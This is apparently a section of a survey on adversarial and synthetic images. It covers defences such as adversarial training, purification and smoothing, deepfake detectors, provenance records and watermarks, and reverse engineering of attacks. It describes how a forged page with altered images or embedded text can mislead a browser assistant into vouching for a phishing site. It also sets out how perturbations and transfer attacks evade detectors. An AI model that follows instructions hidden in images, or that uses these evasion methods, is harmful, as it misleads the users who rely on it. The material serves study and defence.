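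The AI Act probably adds little protection for this insurer. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* includes insurance among the high-risk fields, but the Act's own entry concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A program that reads photographs of damaged cars is probably outside it, so Article 15 would not apply. Article 50 requires the company behind the attacker's image generator to mark its output, and the insurer's program could look for that mark. The attacker might also have to label the picture, since a false insurance claim is hard to describe as a purely personal activity, but a person committing fraud will not label it.

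### Models that look on a person's behalf

An adjuster sees the photographs, but people increasingly ask a vision-language model to look at something for them and read only its answer. Suppose a customer asks an assistant in their browser whether the page on the screen belongs to their bank. The assistant examines a screenshot and says it does, but the page is a forgery, and the attacker has altered an image on it to cause this mistake. The alteration could be a faint perturbation or text in the image that the model treats as an instruction.

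The input is a machine-centric attack because only the model misreads the page. The attacker needs the customer to believe something false and misleads the model to achieve this, but the customer forms that belief without examining the page, so the attack is neither human-centric as defined here nor dual-target. The customer reads the model's answer correctly, and believing it may be quite reasonable if the assistant is usually right. The goal field should record both the model's error and the customer's resulting false belief.

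The chance of success is the chance that the model gives the false answer multiplied by the chance that the customer then believes it. Whether the customer believes it depends on how much they trust the assistant and hardly at all on how the page looks. The typing errors that exposed fake pages in the phishing experiment would not hinder this attacker as long as the customer relies on the assistant. If the customer also looks at the page, they can notice such errors, and the attack becomes a dual-target attack. A blind customer who depends on the assistant's description cannot check the page this way.

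The attacker's access also differs. An attacker usually cannot test a forgery on the person they plan to deceive, but they can open an account with the same assistant and test pages until one works. That page may then mislead the assistant for many customers, whereas an ordinary forgery has to convince each visitor separately.

The AI Act's transparency duties do little about this. One is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, which this customer already knows. An ordinary browser assistant is also unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 15 would probably not require its provider to defend it against altered images.

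If the customer lets the assistant log in by itself, the attack only has to fool the assistant's model, because the assistant types the password into the forged page. The threat model should then list the customer under correction, as the person who may notice the missing money and ask the bank to return it.

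## How defences differ with the target

The owner of a classifier can retrain it, clean its inputs or replace it, but none of this is possible with the people who look at a picture. Defences for people either give them information they cannot get by looking, such as a record of where the picture came from, or teach them to look more carefully.

### Three defences for a model

Adversarial training changes the network itself. Mądry and colleagues write the engineers' task as

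minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The part in brackets is the problem the attacker solves, and the rest is ordinary training. In each round, engineers take a batch of labelled images, use PGD to find a damaging change to each one, and adjust θ so the network does better on the altered images. They repeat the attack every round because changes that fooled the old network may not fool the new one. If PGD takes seven steps, a round needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

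Adversarial training comes with no proof that the network will resist a better attack, and the network learns to resist only the changes in S, the set of image changes allowed during training.

Purification cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. The diffusion version adds enough random noise to mask a faint perturbation. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier classifies the result. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

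This defence has no guarantee either, and it is hard to test. An attacker who knows about the purifier must compute a gradient through many random denoising steps. A common shortcut, BPDA, computes the gradient as if the purifier returned every image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image, but much less well against diffusion models, which change it considerably. A tester who relies on BPDA could therefore overestimate how well a diffusion model defends against attacks.

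Standard tests have had a similar problem. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes its own purifier, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overstated the robustness of diffusion purifiers because it could not exploit their gradients. Other attacks can give very different results. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by a well-known diffusion purifier correctly classified 95.42% of unaltered images but only 21.56% of those from the AdvDiff attack.

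Randomised smoothing does offer a proof. To classify an image x, the software makes many copies, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives that label. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 length below

R = σ · z(p)

can alter the answer, where z is the same function as in the formula for d′. The reason is that changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the winning label must keep its majority.

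For example, if σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, then z(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length could move every value by about 1.5 steps out of 255. A change that uses the full budget of 8/255 on every value has a length of 1.74, far outside the guarantee. The software estimates p from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. More noise would widen the radius but make the copies harder to classify.

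Within that radius, the guarantee covers even attacks not yet invented, but it ensures only that the label will stay the same. If the classifier called the unaltered bus an ostrich, smoothing would preserve the label "ostrich". Even a correct label can become wrong within the radius if the change alters what the picture shows, as with the edited digits of Tramèr and colleagues.

### What people can learn from detectors, records and watermarks

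In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, which delayed 32 services. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how a fake can disrupt real decisions. A detector might have been faster, but it would have estimated whether the picture was AI-generated, while the inspectors checked whether the bridge was damaged.

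A detector gives each picture a score and flags those above a threshold. Researchers often summarise its performance by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The score depends on the fakes used to train the detector. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors on different kinds of face manipulation. Those trained on a single kind had an average AUC of 0.93 on that kind. Across all 60, the average was 0.75 on a mixture of kinds and 0.63 when the genuine pictures also came from another collection.

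The main standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or editing program writes a record of what it did, such as taking or cropping the photograph. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image data, and signs both the record and the hash with a secret key. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a certificate that names the key's owner.

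A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture itself. *PREEMPT* (2026), a method for testing image protection, describes several kinds, including StegaStamp, which hides a recoverable signature in a picture, and Stable Signature, which builds the watermark into the process of generating one. Editing can damage the signal, so the program that reads it usually has to tolerate errors, but greater tolerance means more false alarms. For example, if a watermark is a string of 32 bits and an unmarked picture produces random bits, the picture would match the whole string by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the program accepts up to four wrong bits, chance matches rise to about one in 104,000.

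| Tool | If it finds something | If it finds nothing | On the Maryland photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | The picture resembles fakes the detector has trained on | The picture may be genuine or an unfamiliar kind of fake | Should correctly pass it |
| Signed record | The key's owner signed this record, and the image data have not changed since | Nobody signed the picture, or somebody removed the record | Might give the true place and date |
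| Watermark | The picture probably came from a system that adds this mark, or somebody copied the mark onto it | The picture may be genuine, come from another generator or have lost its mark | Should find nothing |

None of these tools can show that a caption is true. A signed record of the place and date comes closest, because a viewer who opened it would see that it contradicted the story about Wuhan. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer was honest. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) adds that records and watermarks require everyone involved to agree on a standard and cooperate. An attacker can use a generator that adds neither, or remove them before posting.

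### The detector as a second target

Detectors protect people from synthetic media, but they are models themselves, so attackers can fool them with machine-centric attacks.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a collection of altered images for testing detectors, cites a 2020 experiment by Carlini and Farid. Faint perturbations reduced one detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 when the attackers had full access to it, and to 0.22 when they did not. In later tests by Mavali and colleagues, four detectors had an average AUC of 0.875 on unaltered pictures and almost 0 under the strongest attack, which used no knowledge of their internals. A commercial detector, HIVE, fell from 0.989 to 0.766, and its developers confirmed the result.

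An AUC near 0 is worse than guessing, because the detector ranks fakes as more genuine than real photographs. The AUC fell this low partly because both Eddoubi's and Mavali's teams also altered genuine pictures to look fake. Disguising only the fakes would probably lower it less.

One objection is that attackers rarely have access to the detector. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark, calls white-box attacks, which require that access, largely unrealistic for this reason. Mamede and colleagues tested how much access matters by running two attack methods on 2,000 manipulated faces with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With full access, both methods made the detectors miss over 99% of the fakes they had previously caught. When the attacks used a single other detector as a substitute, the average success rate fell to 7% for one method and 20% for the other.

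These averages understate the risk to the defender because they include many badly chosen substitutes. Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a network design, training data or pretraining (general training before a network learns a specific task). Many developers start from the same public pretrained networks, so an attacker may be able to guess which one a detector uses.

Mamede and colleagues also calculated how often an attacker could succeed by choosing the best substitute for each picture. Even after they excluded every substitute with the target's exact network design or its complete set of training fakes, the attacks succeeded 64% of the time. This is an upper limit, because the attacker would have to know which version of each picture works. For most targets, the attacker had 60 versions to choose from (30 substitutes and two methods), and would reach the limit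 by submitting all of them to the detector and reading its answers, but not with only one attempt. A platform can therefore make the attack harder by restricting how often a user may query its detector.

An attacker can also compute one perturbation against several substitutes at once. Eddoubi and colleagues did this with seven detectors and tested the results on five recent ones that other teams had trained. At a budget of 16/255, the AUC fell by 20–25% for three of them, and by 63% and 81% for the other two. In a separate test, random noise within the same limits lowered the AUC by at most 16%, while the computed perturbations lowered it by at least 65%.

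Some attacks do not need a substitute model. *WildFakeToolBench* (October 2026) collected public advice on photography, image editing and evading detection, and turned it into image-processing tools. It used no feedback from a detector to design the tools or choose their settings. Each of the six detectors tested was vulnerable to at least one tool. Lack of access to a detector therefore makes an attack less reliable but does not prevent it.

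The next objection is that the changes may visibly degrade the picture and reveal the forgery to viewers. Eddoubi and colleagues measured the damage with SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.85 at a budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255, and they do not claim that viewers would miss the changes. Mavali and colleagues criticise the larger budgets for producing poor-looking pictures, and kept their own attacks within 8/255. WildFakeToolBench kept only results with an SSIM of at least 0.75. However, SSIM does not measure viewers' judgements, and they might readily accept a degraded picture as a poor photograph. The objection therefore rules out only the crudest attacks.

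Ordinary image processing might also destroy the perturbation. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that light JPEG compression helps the detectors slightly, but attacked images generally still fool them after compression or blurring. Mavali and colleagues simulated the worst damage that social media might cause, which reduced the average AUC to 0.67 without an attack and to 0.28 with one.

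A third objection is that provenance does not rest on a classifier, which is true of signed records. A perturbation does not help forge a signature, and changing a single pixel makes the hash check fail. An attacker would have to use another method, such as removing the record or stealing a key. They could also display a forged picture on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its output. The record would be accurate, since a camera did take the photograph, but a viewer could easily conclude that the scene was real. The objection applies less well to watermarks, because the programs that read them are often trained networks.

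Defences for models can also protect a detector. Mavali and colleagues rebuilt some detectors on a network that other researchers had made resistant to attacks, and the AUC under the strongest attack rose from 0.0 to 0.757. Adversarial training can help too, but Mamede and colleagues report that in the tests in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, its benefits became less reliable when the pictures came from a different collection.

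A detector gives attackers a machine to fool, but it can still make people safer. Suppose viewers alone miss 60% of forgeries, and a detector under attack misses 65%. If viewers keep judging for themselves and the errors are independent, 39% of forgeries fool both. But if viewers accept everything the detector passes, 65% succeed, which is worse than having no detector. Those viewers would benefit from a detector that isn't under attack and misses only 10%. A detector therefore protects people best when they treat a pass as weak evidence that an image is real.

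### Shared and rephotographed pictures

Detectors can also fail without any attack. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent 10,000 genuine and 10,000 AI-generated images through social media or messaging services two to six times each. They also made "re-digitised" versions by scanning or photographing printouts and by photographing screens and projections. They tested 17 detectors, after training most of them on other AI images and on part of their own dataset.

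The study also included 192 people, who looked at either everyday scenes or subjects such as war, disasters and politics. Each person judged 120 pictures, saw two more as examples in all three conditions, and took the test again. The table gives the share of AI images that each observer detected.

| Observer | Original | Shared online | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB (best detector overall) | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
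| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| DNF | 90.6% | 91.0% | 0.1% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| People, everyday scenes, before examples | 64.9% | 46.9% | 42.0% |
| People, everyday scenes, after examples | 66.4% | 66.3% | 63.2% |
| People, news subjects, before examples | 46.2% | 23.3% | 29.2% |
| People, news subjects, after examples | 58.6% | 42.2% | 38.4% |

SAFE caught more of the original fakes than any other detector, but once people had shared or rephotographed the pictures, it classified nearly every one as real. DNF handled shared pictures but failed on rephotographed ones. AIDE was the most consistent, although it classified about a fifth of the genuine pictures as AI-generated. A high score on original files therefore poorly predicts how a detector will do on shared or rephotographed pictures.

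Averaged over all conditions, people caught 42.1% of the fakes before the examples and 55.9% afterwards. Their accuracy on genuine pictures rose from 77.5% to 81.9%. These rates give a d′ of 0.56 before and 1.06 after, so people became better at telling fake pictures from genuine ones, not just more suspicious.

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the examples, but every participant saw them, so there was no comparison group that took the test twice without them. The study used 240 test pictures, 120 for each group, which suggests that participants saw the same pictures both times. If so, seeing the pictures a second time could explain part of the improvement.

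Li and colleagues also describe a "trust crisis", because 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the other group said they would choose "AI-generated" when in doubt. Participants' answers leaned the other way, with a criterion of about +0.5 before the examples and +0.4 after. People may not judge doubtful pictures the way they say they do.

### Thirty minutes of training for intelligence analysts

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested more thorough training on 32 US government intelligence analysts, publishing the results in June 2026. Each analyst judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute online presentation by an expert, and then judged 40 different pictures.

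The presentation used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. It covered five kinds of fault: impossible anatomy, an artificial style, objects that could not work, violations of physics (such as inconsistent shadows), and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense. The real images also had faults, such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a fault does not prove an image is AI-generated.

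The table gives the published gains and a recalculation from the paper's own regression coefficients.

| Pictures | Published gain, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Recalculated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 2.7 to 15.4 | About 5.5 |
| Real | 14.2 | 0.7 to 27.7 | About 3 |
| AI-generated | 4 | −5.8 to 13.8 | About 8 |

The gains need recalculating because the published ones do not appear to measure the effect of training. One group saw picture set A before training and set B afterwards, and the other saw them in the reverse order. According to the coefficients, accuracy rose from 72% to 73% in the first group and from 68% to 78% in the second. The published gain of 9 points is the difference between these rises. Both groups received the same training, so subtracting one rise from the other cancels its effect, and the result mostly reflects set A being easier. Averaging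 the rises instead cancels the difference in difficulty between the sets.

The problem is clearest for portraits, where the published gain of 39.8 points from a starting accuracy of 69.3% would raise the analysts' accuracy above 100%.

Kamali and colleagues conclude that the analysts improved mainly on real images, but the recalculated gains, accurate to about one point, suggest that the analysts improved more on AI-generated ones. The paper's separate analysis of sensitivity and criterion avoids the problem by averaging over both groups, and its results fit the recalculated gains better. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and the criterion moved slightly, but not significantly, towards "AI".

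The training still seems to have helped without making the analysts reject more genuine photographs. That would be an improvement on an earlier course, described by Kamali and colleagues and given to other participants. That course raised accuracy on GAN faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. But all 32 analysts took the training, so practice may account for some of the gain. Nobody tested them again days or weeks later, and the AI images came from generators that are now at least two years old.

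### People as a check on a model

Human review is a natural defence against machine-centric attacks, because people can often still recognise what the picture shows. A reviewer who looks at the altered bus will see a bus, and the mismatch with the model's answer, "ostrich", exposes the attack even though the perturbation is invisible. The best question to ask the reviewer is "What is this?", before they learn the model's answer. A reviewer asked whether anyone has tampered with the picture may find nothing wrong, because the attacker made the perturbation faint to escape notice.

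The reviewer also has to inspect images in the form the model receives them, because checking only full-size files would miss Lohn's scaling attack. Poisoned training images can also pass review because their labels are correct.

Reviewers' time is the other limit. If a platform receives a million pictures a day and a reviewer spends five seconds on each, the work takes about 1,390 hours a day, or 174 eight-hour shifts. Most systems can therefore have people check only a sample, or the cases where a mistake would be serious.

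Human review is much less effective when the model under attack is a detector, because the reviewer may be no better at judging a picture's origin than the people the detector is meant to protect. The reviewer then needs evidence from outside the picture, such as an earlier copy or a call to the person it shows.

### Perturbations that protect one's own pictures

People can also use a machine-centric attack to defend themselves against a human-centric one. Before posting a photograph, the owner adds a faint perturbation that makes a generative editor produce a bad result, so that nobody can easily turn the photograph into a convincing fake. Many editors first use an encoder E to turn the photograph into a list of numbers. One method looks for the perturbation that solves

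minimise ‖E(x + δ) − t‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where t is the list of numbers for an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square. People still see the original photograph, while the editor works from something close to the grey square. The owner has good intentions, so this would not be an attack under DARPA's definition, but the intended target is a model and the method is the same.

Well-known tools include PhotoGuard, for ordinary photographs, and Mist and Glaze, for artworks. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) tests whether someone misusing an image protected by any of the three can still get a realistic edit that follows the written instruction. If they can, the protection has not fully worked.

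How long the protection lasts depends on what other people do with the picture. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that the owner has to choose a perturbation before publishing, usually by testing it on one editor. Anyone who copies the picture can clean it and then use a different editor. Cleaning can be as simple as JPEG compression, which weakens fine patterns, or it can use the same diffusion purification that protects classifiers. Some programs learn a protection tool's typical patterns and subtract them. The owner cannot update copies already in circulation, so a picture that is safe today may become editable when a new method appears.

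Recent work has made the protection more durable against changes to the editor. *VETO* (2026) computes perturbations against FLUX.2, a current image editor, and these also worked on several modified versions of it and on a smaller model from the same family. This is useful because people often run such variants, but it does not show that the perturbations would work on another company's editor. *VETO* also describes changes to the image, such as those from ordinary processing, as a well-known challenge for these methods and proposes ways to prepare for them. According to *PREEMPT*, watermarks have the same weakness, since both methods depend on a signal that must survive later editing.

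Even a perturbation that survived all of this would have limits. *BlurGuard* (2025), another protection method, acknowledges that it does not stop people from editing a picture by hand. It also fails once an unprotected copy is public, because anyone can edit that copy. Someone whose photographs have been online for years can therefore protect only new pictures, and a forger may be able to use the old ones.

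## Working back from a deceptive image to the tools that made it

Someone investigating a deceptive image often has only the image, without the original photograph, the attacker's code or any record of the attacker's earlier attempts. Reverse engineering of deceptions (RED), which Yao and colleagues pursue for both families of attack, has to recover the attacker's tools and target from the image.

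Detection determines only whether there was an attack. For generated images, *Reverse engineering of generative models* (Asnani, Yin and colleagues, 2023) ranks three tasks by difficulty. Detection labels an image genuine or fake. Attribution picks the generator from a fixed list. Model parsing infers the generator's design settings, even if that generator was not in the training data.

Gong, Yao and colleagues make a similar distinction for adversarial examples in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*. A rough measure of how an image differs from ordinary ones can be enough to detect an attack, while RED has to recover the perturbation itself. A detector can run first and pass the images it flags to RED.

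### Separating the perturbation from the photograph

The investigator has only the sum x′ = x + δ. Any photograph x could be the original if δ made up the difference, so arithmetic alone cannot separate the two. Gong and colleagues use a denoiser D, a network that takes an altered image and returns a cleaned one:

x̂ = D(x′)

δ̂ = x′ − x̂.

Here x̂ is the estimate of the original image and δ̂ is the estimate of the perturbation. Purification keeps only x̂, but an investigator uses δ̂ as evidence.

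Gong and colleagues trained D in the obvious way, by making many adversarial examples from known photographs and reducing the average pixel difference between x̂ and x. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with three attack methods and five victim networks. The cleaned images looked close to the originals, but the victim network gave them the original's label in only 42.8% of cases.

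The earlier linear classifier example helps explain the failure. A computed change moved the classifier's score about fifty times as far as a random change of the same size. A denoiser that leaves a little of the attack behind can therefore affect the label far more than one that makes random errors of the same size, even though the pixel difference counts both errors equally.

Their own method, CDD-RED (class-discriminative denoising), adds two terms to the training loss. It minimises the average of

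‖x̂ − x‖₁ + λ [CE(f̂(x̂), f̂(x)) + CE(f̂(x + δ̂), f̂(x′))].

The first term is the pixel difference. CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when two predictions disagree, and f̂ is a classifier the investigator has, either the victim or a substitute. The second term penalises the denoiser if the cleaned image and the true original get different predictions. The third term measures whether the true original, with the estimated perturbation added, fools f̂ in the same way as the attacked image. The weight λ was 0.025.

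Gong and colleagues also cropped and padded the training images and pasted parts of one into another. These operations move pixels without changing their values, so they preserve the perturbation, whereas blurring would damage it.

They score the result at the level of pixels, predictions and explanation maps. The table covers the first two and includes denoised smoothing, an existing defence that puts a denoiser in front of a classifier.

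| Measure | Plain denoising | Denoised smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the original (lower is better) | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Cleaned image gets the original's label | 42.8% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Original plus estimated perturbation gets the attacked image's label | 72.0% | 72.5% | 80.4% |

Plain denoising has the smallest pixel error but restores the label least often. Denoised smoothing restores the label slightly more often than CDD-RED, but it removes too much from the image and so overestimates the perturbation. CDD-RED's advantage is therefore in recovering the perturbation δ, which is what an investigator needs.

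The third level compares explanation maps. In one example, an attacker had made a network label a ptarmigan, a kind of bird, as a shower curtain. If the map for the recovered attack matches the map for the real one, the recovered map shows which part of the picture the attack exploited. CDD-RED's maps overlapped with the true ones more than the other two methods' maps did. Maps are imperfect evidence, though, because an attacker can alter them too, as Dombrowski and colleagues showed.

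CDD-RED also worked on attacks that were not in its training data. On AutoAttack, it restored the original image's label in 94.6% of cases. Plain denoising did so in 84.7%, so the 42.8% figure depends heavily on the attacks in the test. CDD-RED restored only 36.3% of labels when the attacker knew the denoiser and computed perturbations to survive it, with a budget of 20/255.

Investigators may not need CDD-RED to recover an attacked image's false label or true class. Anyone with the victim model can get the false label by running the image through it, and a person can usually name the true class by looking. The perturbation is harder to recover without CDD-RED, and it may contain traces of the attacker's method. Gong and colleagues compared attacks from 15 combinations of method and victim model, and found that the recovered perturbations reproduced the similarities between the real ones.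 An investigator could therefore match a new attack to the most similar one in a library of known attacks. Attacks by the one-step fast gradient sign method resembled one another across different victim models, which would make the method easier to recognise than the victim.

### Inferring which model the attacker worked against

The formula δ = A(x, f, ε) includes the victim model f, so δ might reveal something about f. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict four traits of the victim from an attack: its architecture (five types), the width of its filters (three sizes), its activation function (three kinds of rule applied to each intermediate number), and the share of its weights removed (three levels). These combine to give 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 victim models, which the researchers attacked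 with seven methods.

The three inputs compared were the adversarial example, a denoiser's estimate of the perturbation, and the true perturbation. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 for victim models of a single architecture. Fixing the architecture leaves three traits with three options each, so guessing would score 33%.

| Attack | Adversarial example | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
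|---|---|---|---|
| One-step fast gradient sign | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| CW, which looks for a small L2 change | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
| NES, which estimates gradients from queries | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square Attack, which searches at random | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

The results in the last column are not achievable in practice, because an investigator with the true perturbation would already have the original photograph. The middle column shows what is realistic. For the CW attack, the two columns differ by 32 points because the perturbation contains almost all the information about the victim, but the denoiser recovers only part of it. On larger pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, the estimated perturbation from a standard CW attack gave 35.3%, barely better than guessing, while the true one gave 89.4%.

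Tracing Square Attack fails for a different reason. The attack tries random changes and keeps those that help, without computing or estimating a gradient, so its perturbations depend little on the victim's design. Even the true perturbation gave only 44%, so a better denoiser would not help.

Accuracy also falls when the attack differs from those in training. A network trained on one method did reasonably well on closely related methods, such as other gradient attacks with the same norm, and poorly on the rest. Training on a mixture of attacks helped with everything except Square Attack. Weak perturbations were harder to interpret than strong ones, and adversarially trained victims were harder to identify than ordinary ones.

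In a transfer attack, the method of Yao, Liu and colleagues identifies the substitute model, because the attack is computed using that model. This reveals part of the attacker's toolkit, but the investigator needs other evidence to find the intended target. They also found that attacks that transfer easily between two models are hard to trace to one of them, because the two models have similar gradients.

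Knowing the substitute's traits can still help a defender, who can switch to a model with different ones. In one experiment, transfer attacks reduced accuracy to 0% on a model with the same traits as the substitute. A model with a different filter width, activation function and share of removed weights classified 66.3% of the attacked images correctly, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. An attacker who noticed the switch could choose a new substitute.

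All 135 victim models were small convolutional networks. The four traits describe only a type of model, because many networks would share a trait such as a filter width of 5.

### Inferring the design of a generator

The formula for a generated face includes no victim model, but the generator leaves traces in every picture it makes. Asnani and colleagues introduced model parsing, which uses these traces to infer the generator's design. One network estimates the generator's fingerprint from a single picture, and a second predicts the design from the fingerprint. Meta AI announced the work in 2021 in *Reverse engineering generative models from a single deepfake image* and presented it as a way to detect deepfakes and attribute them to a generator.

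The predictions cover 37 settings, or hyperparameters. Ten concern the loss functions used to train the generator, 18 are yes-or-no features of its architecture, and nine are quantities such as the number of layers. Asnani and colleagues' method did not model the links between settings. For example, a generator with more layers usually has more parameters, and engineers rarely use the two common pixel losses, L1 and L2, together.

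*Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (Guo, Asnani and colleagues, 2023) represents these links as a graph. Each yes-or-no setting is a node, and each quantity has three nodes for low, middle and high ranges. An arrow joins two nodes if one setting often occurs when the other does. The software first extracts traces from the picture, using a branch that keeps the full resolution because shrinking would erase faint patterns. It turns these traces into a value for each node and passes information along the arrows. It also merges related nodes into groups, such as all pixel losses, and later separates them to make the final predictions.

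Guo and colleagues used 1,000 images from each of 140 generators, including diffusion models. They trained on images from 125 generators and tested on images from others, then repeated this with different splits.

| Method | Loss functions correct | Yes-or-no features correct | Average error on quantities, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network (ResNet-50) | 77.7% | 69.0% | 16.3% |
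| Asnani and colleagues' method | 78.9% | 70.8% | 13.9% |
| Graph method | 83.3% | 77.5% | 12.0% |

These results are good for unfamiliar generators, but they are not accurate enough to give a reliable profile. On average, the graph method gets about four of the 18 architectural features wrong. If its errors were independent, it would get all 28 yes-or-no answers right for only about one picture in 600. The errors are probably not independent, since the method relies on links between settings, but a completely correct profile is still likely to be rare.

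The graph method predicted architecture better when the collection included diffusion models. Guo and colleagues think this is because diffusion models have similar architectures, which makes their features easier to predict. That similarity would also make the predictions less useful for identifying a generator, because a correct description would fit many of them. The method also cannot predict a setting outside its list, such as a newer activation function.

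A profile can help even when it is partly wrong, because two pictures from the same generator should produce similar mistakes. Guo and colleagues tested whether comparing profiles could show that two fakes came from the same generator. The graph method was right for 85.9% of pairs. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected 77.2% of the pairs that shared a generator. HiFi-Net, which they had trained to name generators from a fixed list, did about as well as the graph method on familiar generators but much worse on new ones.

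A false-alarm rate of 5% matters more as a case grows. A set of 100 fakes forms 4,950 pairs, and even if every fake came from a different generator, the method would link about 250 of those pairs. An investigator could use such links to decide what to examine next, but would need other evidence before treating the fakes as one campaign.

### Finding the altered region

If an attacker changed only part of a photograph, the location of the change may reveal more than the generator does. An altered number plate suggests a different purpose from an altered face. Manipulation localisation produces a mask, a second image that marks the changed pixels.

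A passive method works on any picture, with no preparation. It looks for places where colour, fine texture or noise does not match the surroundings. HiFi-Net has a module for this. According to *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the network processes a picture at several resolutions and combines its colours with its high-frequency detail, the abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The module can mark both conventionally edited regions and those from a generative model.

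A proactive method requires the owner to add a faint, known signal to the picture before publishing it. Software later looks for the signal, and areas where it is missing or damaged have probably been changed. The investigator can therefore compare the picture against a known reference, which a passive method lacks. But the signal, like a watermark, has to survive later editing.

Neither kind of mask shows whether an edit was deceptive. A photographer who removes dust from a portrait and a forger who removes a person from a crowd both leave an altered region. A synthetic portrait has no genuine part to compare with the rest, and the mask for the Maryland photograph would correctly be empty.

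### The shared method and its limits

For both families, researchers first estimate what the attacker's tool added to an image and then train a network to recognise traits of the tool from that estimate. They know the correct answers for training because they made the attacks or generated the pictures themselves.

The first step is harder to define for generated images. The altered bus has a real original, so the perturbation is an exact difference. A synthetic portrait has none. Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *ManiFPT*, propose a substitute: the generator's artefact is

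a = x_G − x*,

where x_G is the generated image and x* the closest real one. In practice, they search the generator's training pictures for x*. This looks like the perturbation estimate x′ − x̂, but x* is only the nearest picture available, and nobody started from it to make x_G. They found that the choice of loss function and the way a generator enlarges its internal image had the greatest effect on these artefacts, which gives some support to the idea that a picture can reveal design choices.

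| Question | Adversarial example | Generated or edited image |
|---|---|---|
| What does the software estimate first? | The perturbation | The generator's fingerprint, or the altered region |
| What can it then infer? | The attack method and traits of the model in the formula | Design settings of the generator |
| Can this reveal the intended target? | Sometimes, but a transfer attack points to the substitute | No, because the picture was not computed against a viewer |
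| What weakens the evidence? | Unfamiliar attacks, small perturbations, random search | Unfamiliar generators, compression, blur |

The two families therefore differ most in what an investigator can learn about the target. For a synthetic portrait, evidence about the target has to come from outside the picture.

### Newer generators and damaged pictures

Mou and colleagues tested attribution on 31 generators, 17 open and 14 commercial, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They left out GANs, which they considered outdated. Naming a generator from a list is easier than parsing its design, but both rely on faint traces in the image, so damage that defeats attribution is likely to affect parsing too.

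Each method was trained on pictures of many subjects, then tested on compressed or blurred versions. In a separate test, it was trained on only one subject (cats, human faces or bedrooms) and tested on identifying the generators of pictures of other subjects. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Method | Undamaged | JPEG quality 65 | JPEG quality 30 | Strong blur | New subjects, undamaged |
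|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-Net | 96.8% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 10.2% | 56.4% |
| DNA-Det | 92.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 12.1% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7% | 77.3% | 60.3% | 36.4% | 22.1% |
| RepMix | 90.0% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 19.0% | 64.3% |

HiFi-Net has the highest score on undamaged pictures but becomes almost useless after moderate compression, which barely affects RepMix. Compression therefore destroys only some of the traces, and some methods depend on those. ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, performs fairly well on damaged pictures but poorly on new subjects, probably because it learned what each generator's cats look like rather than what all that generator's pictures have in common. RepMix was the best of these four on pictures that were both damaged and of new subjects, at 49.4%.

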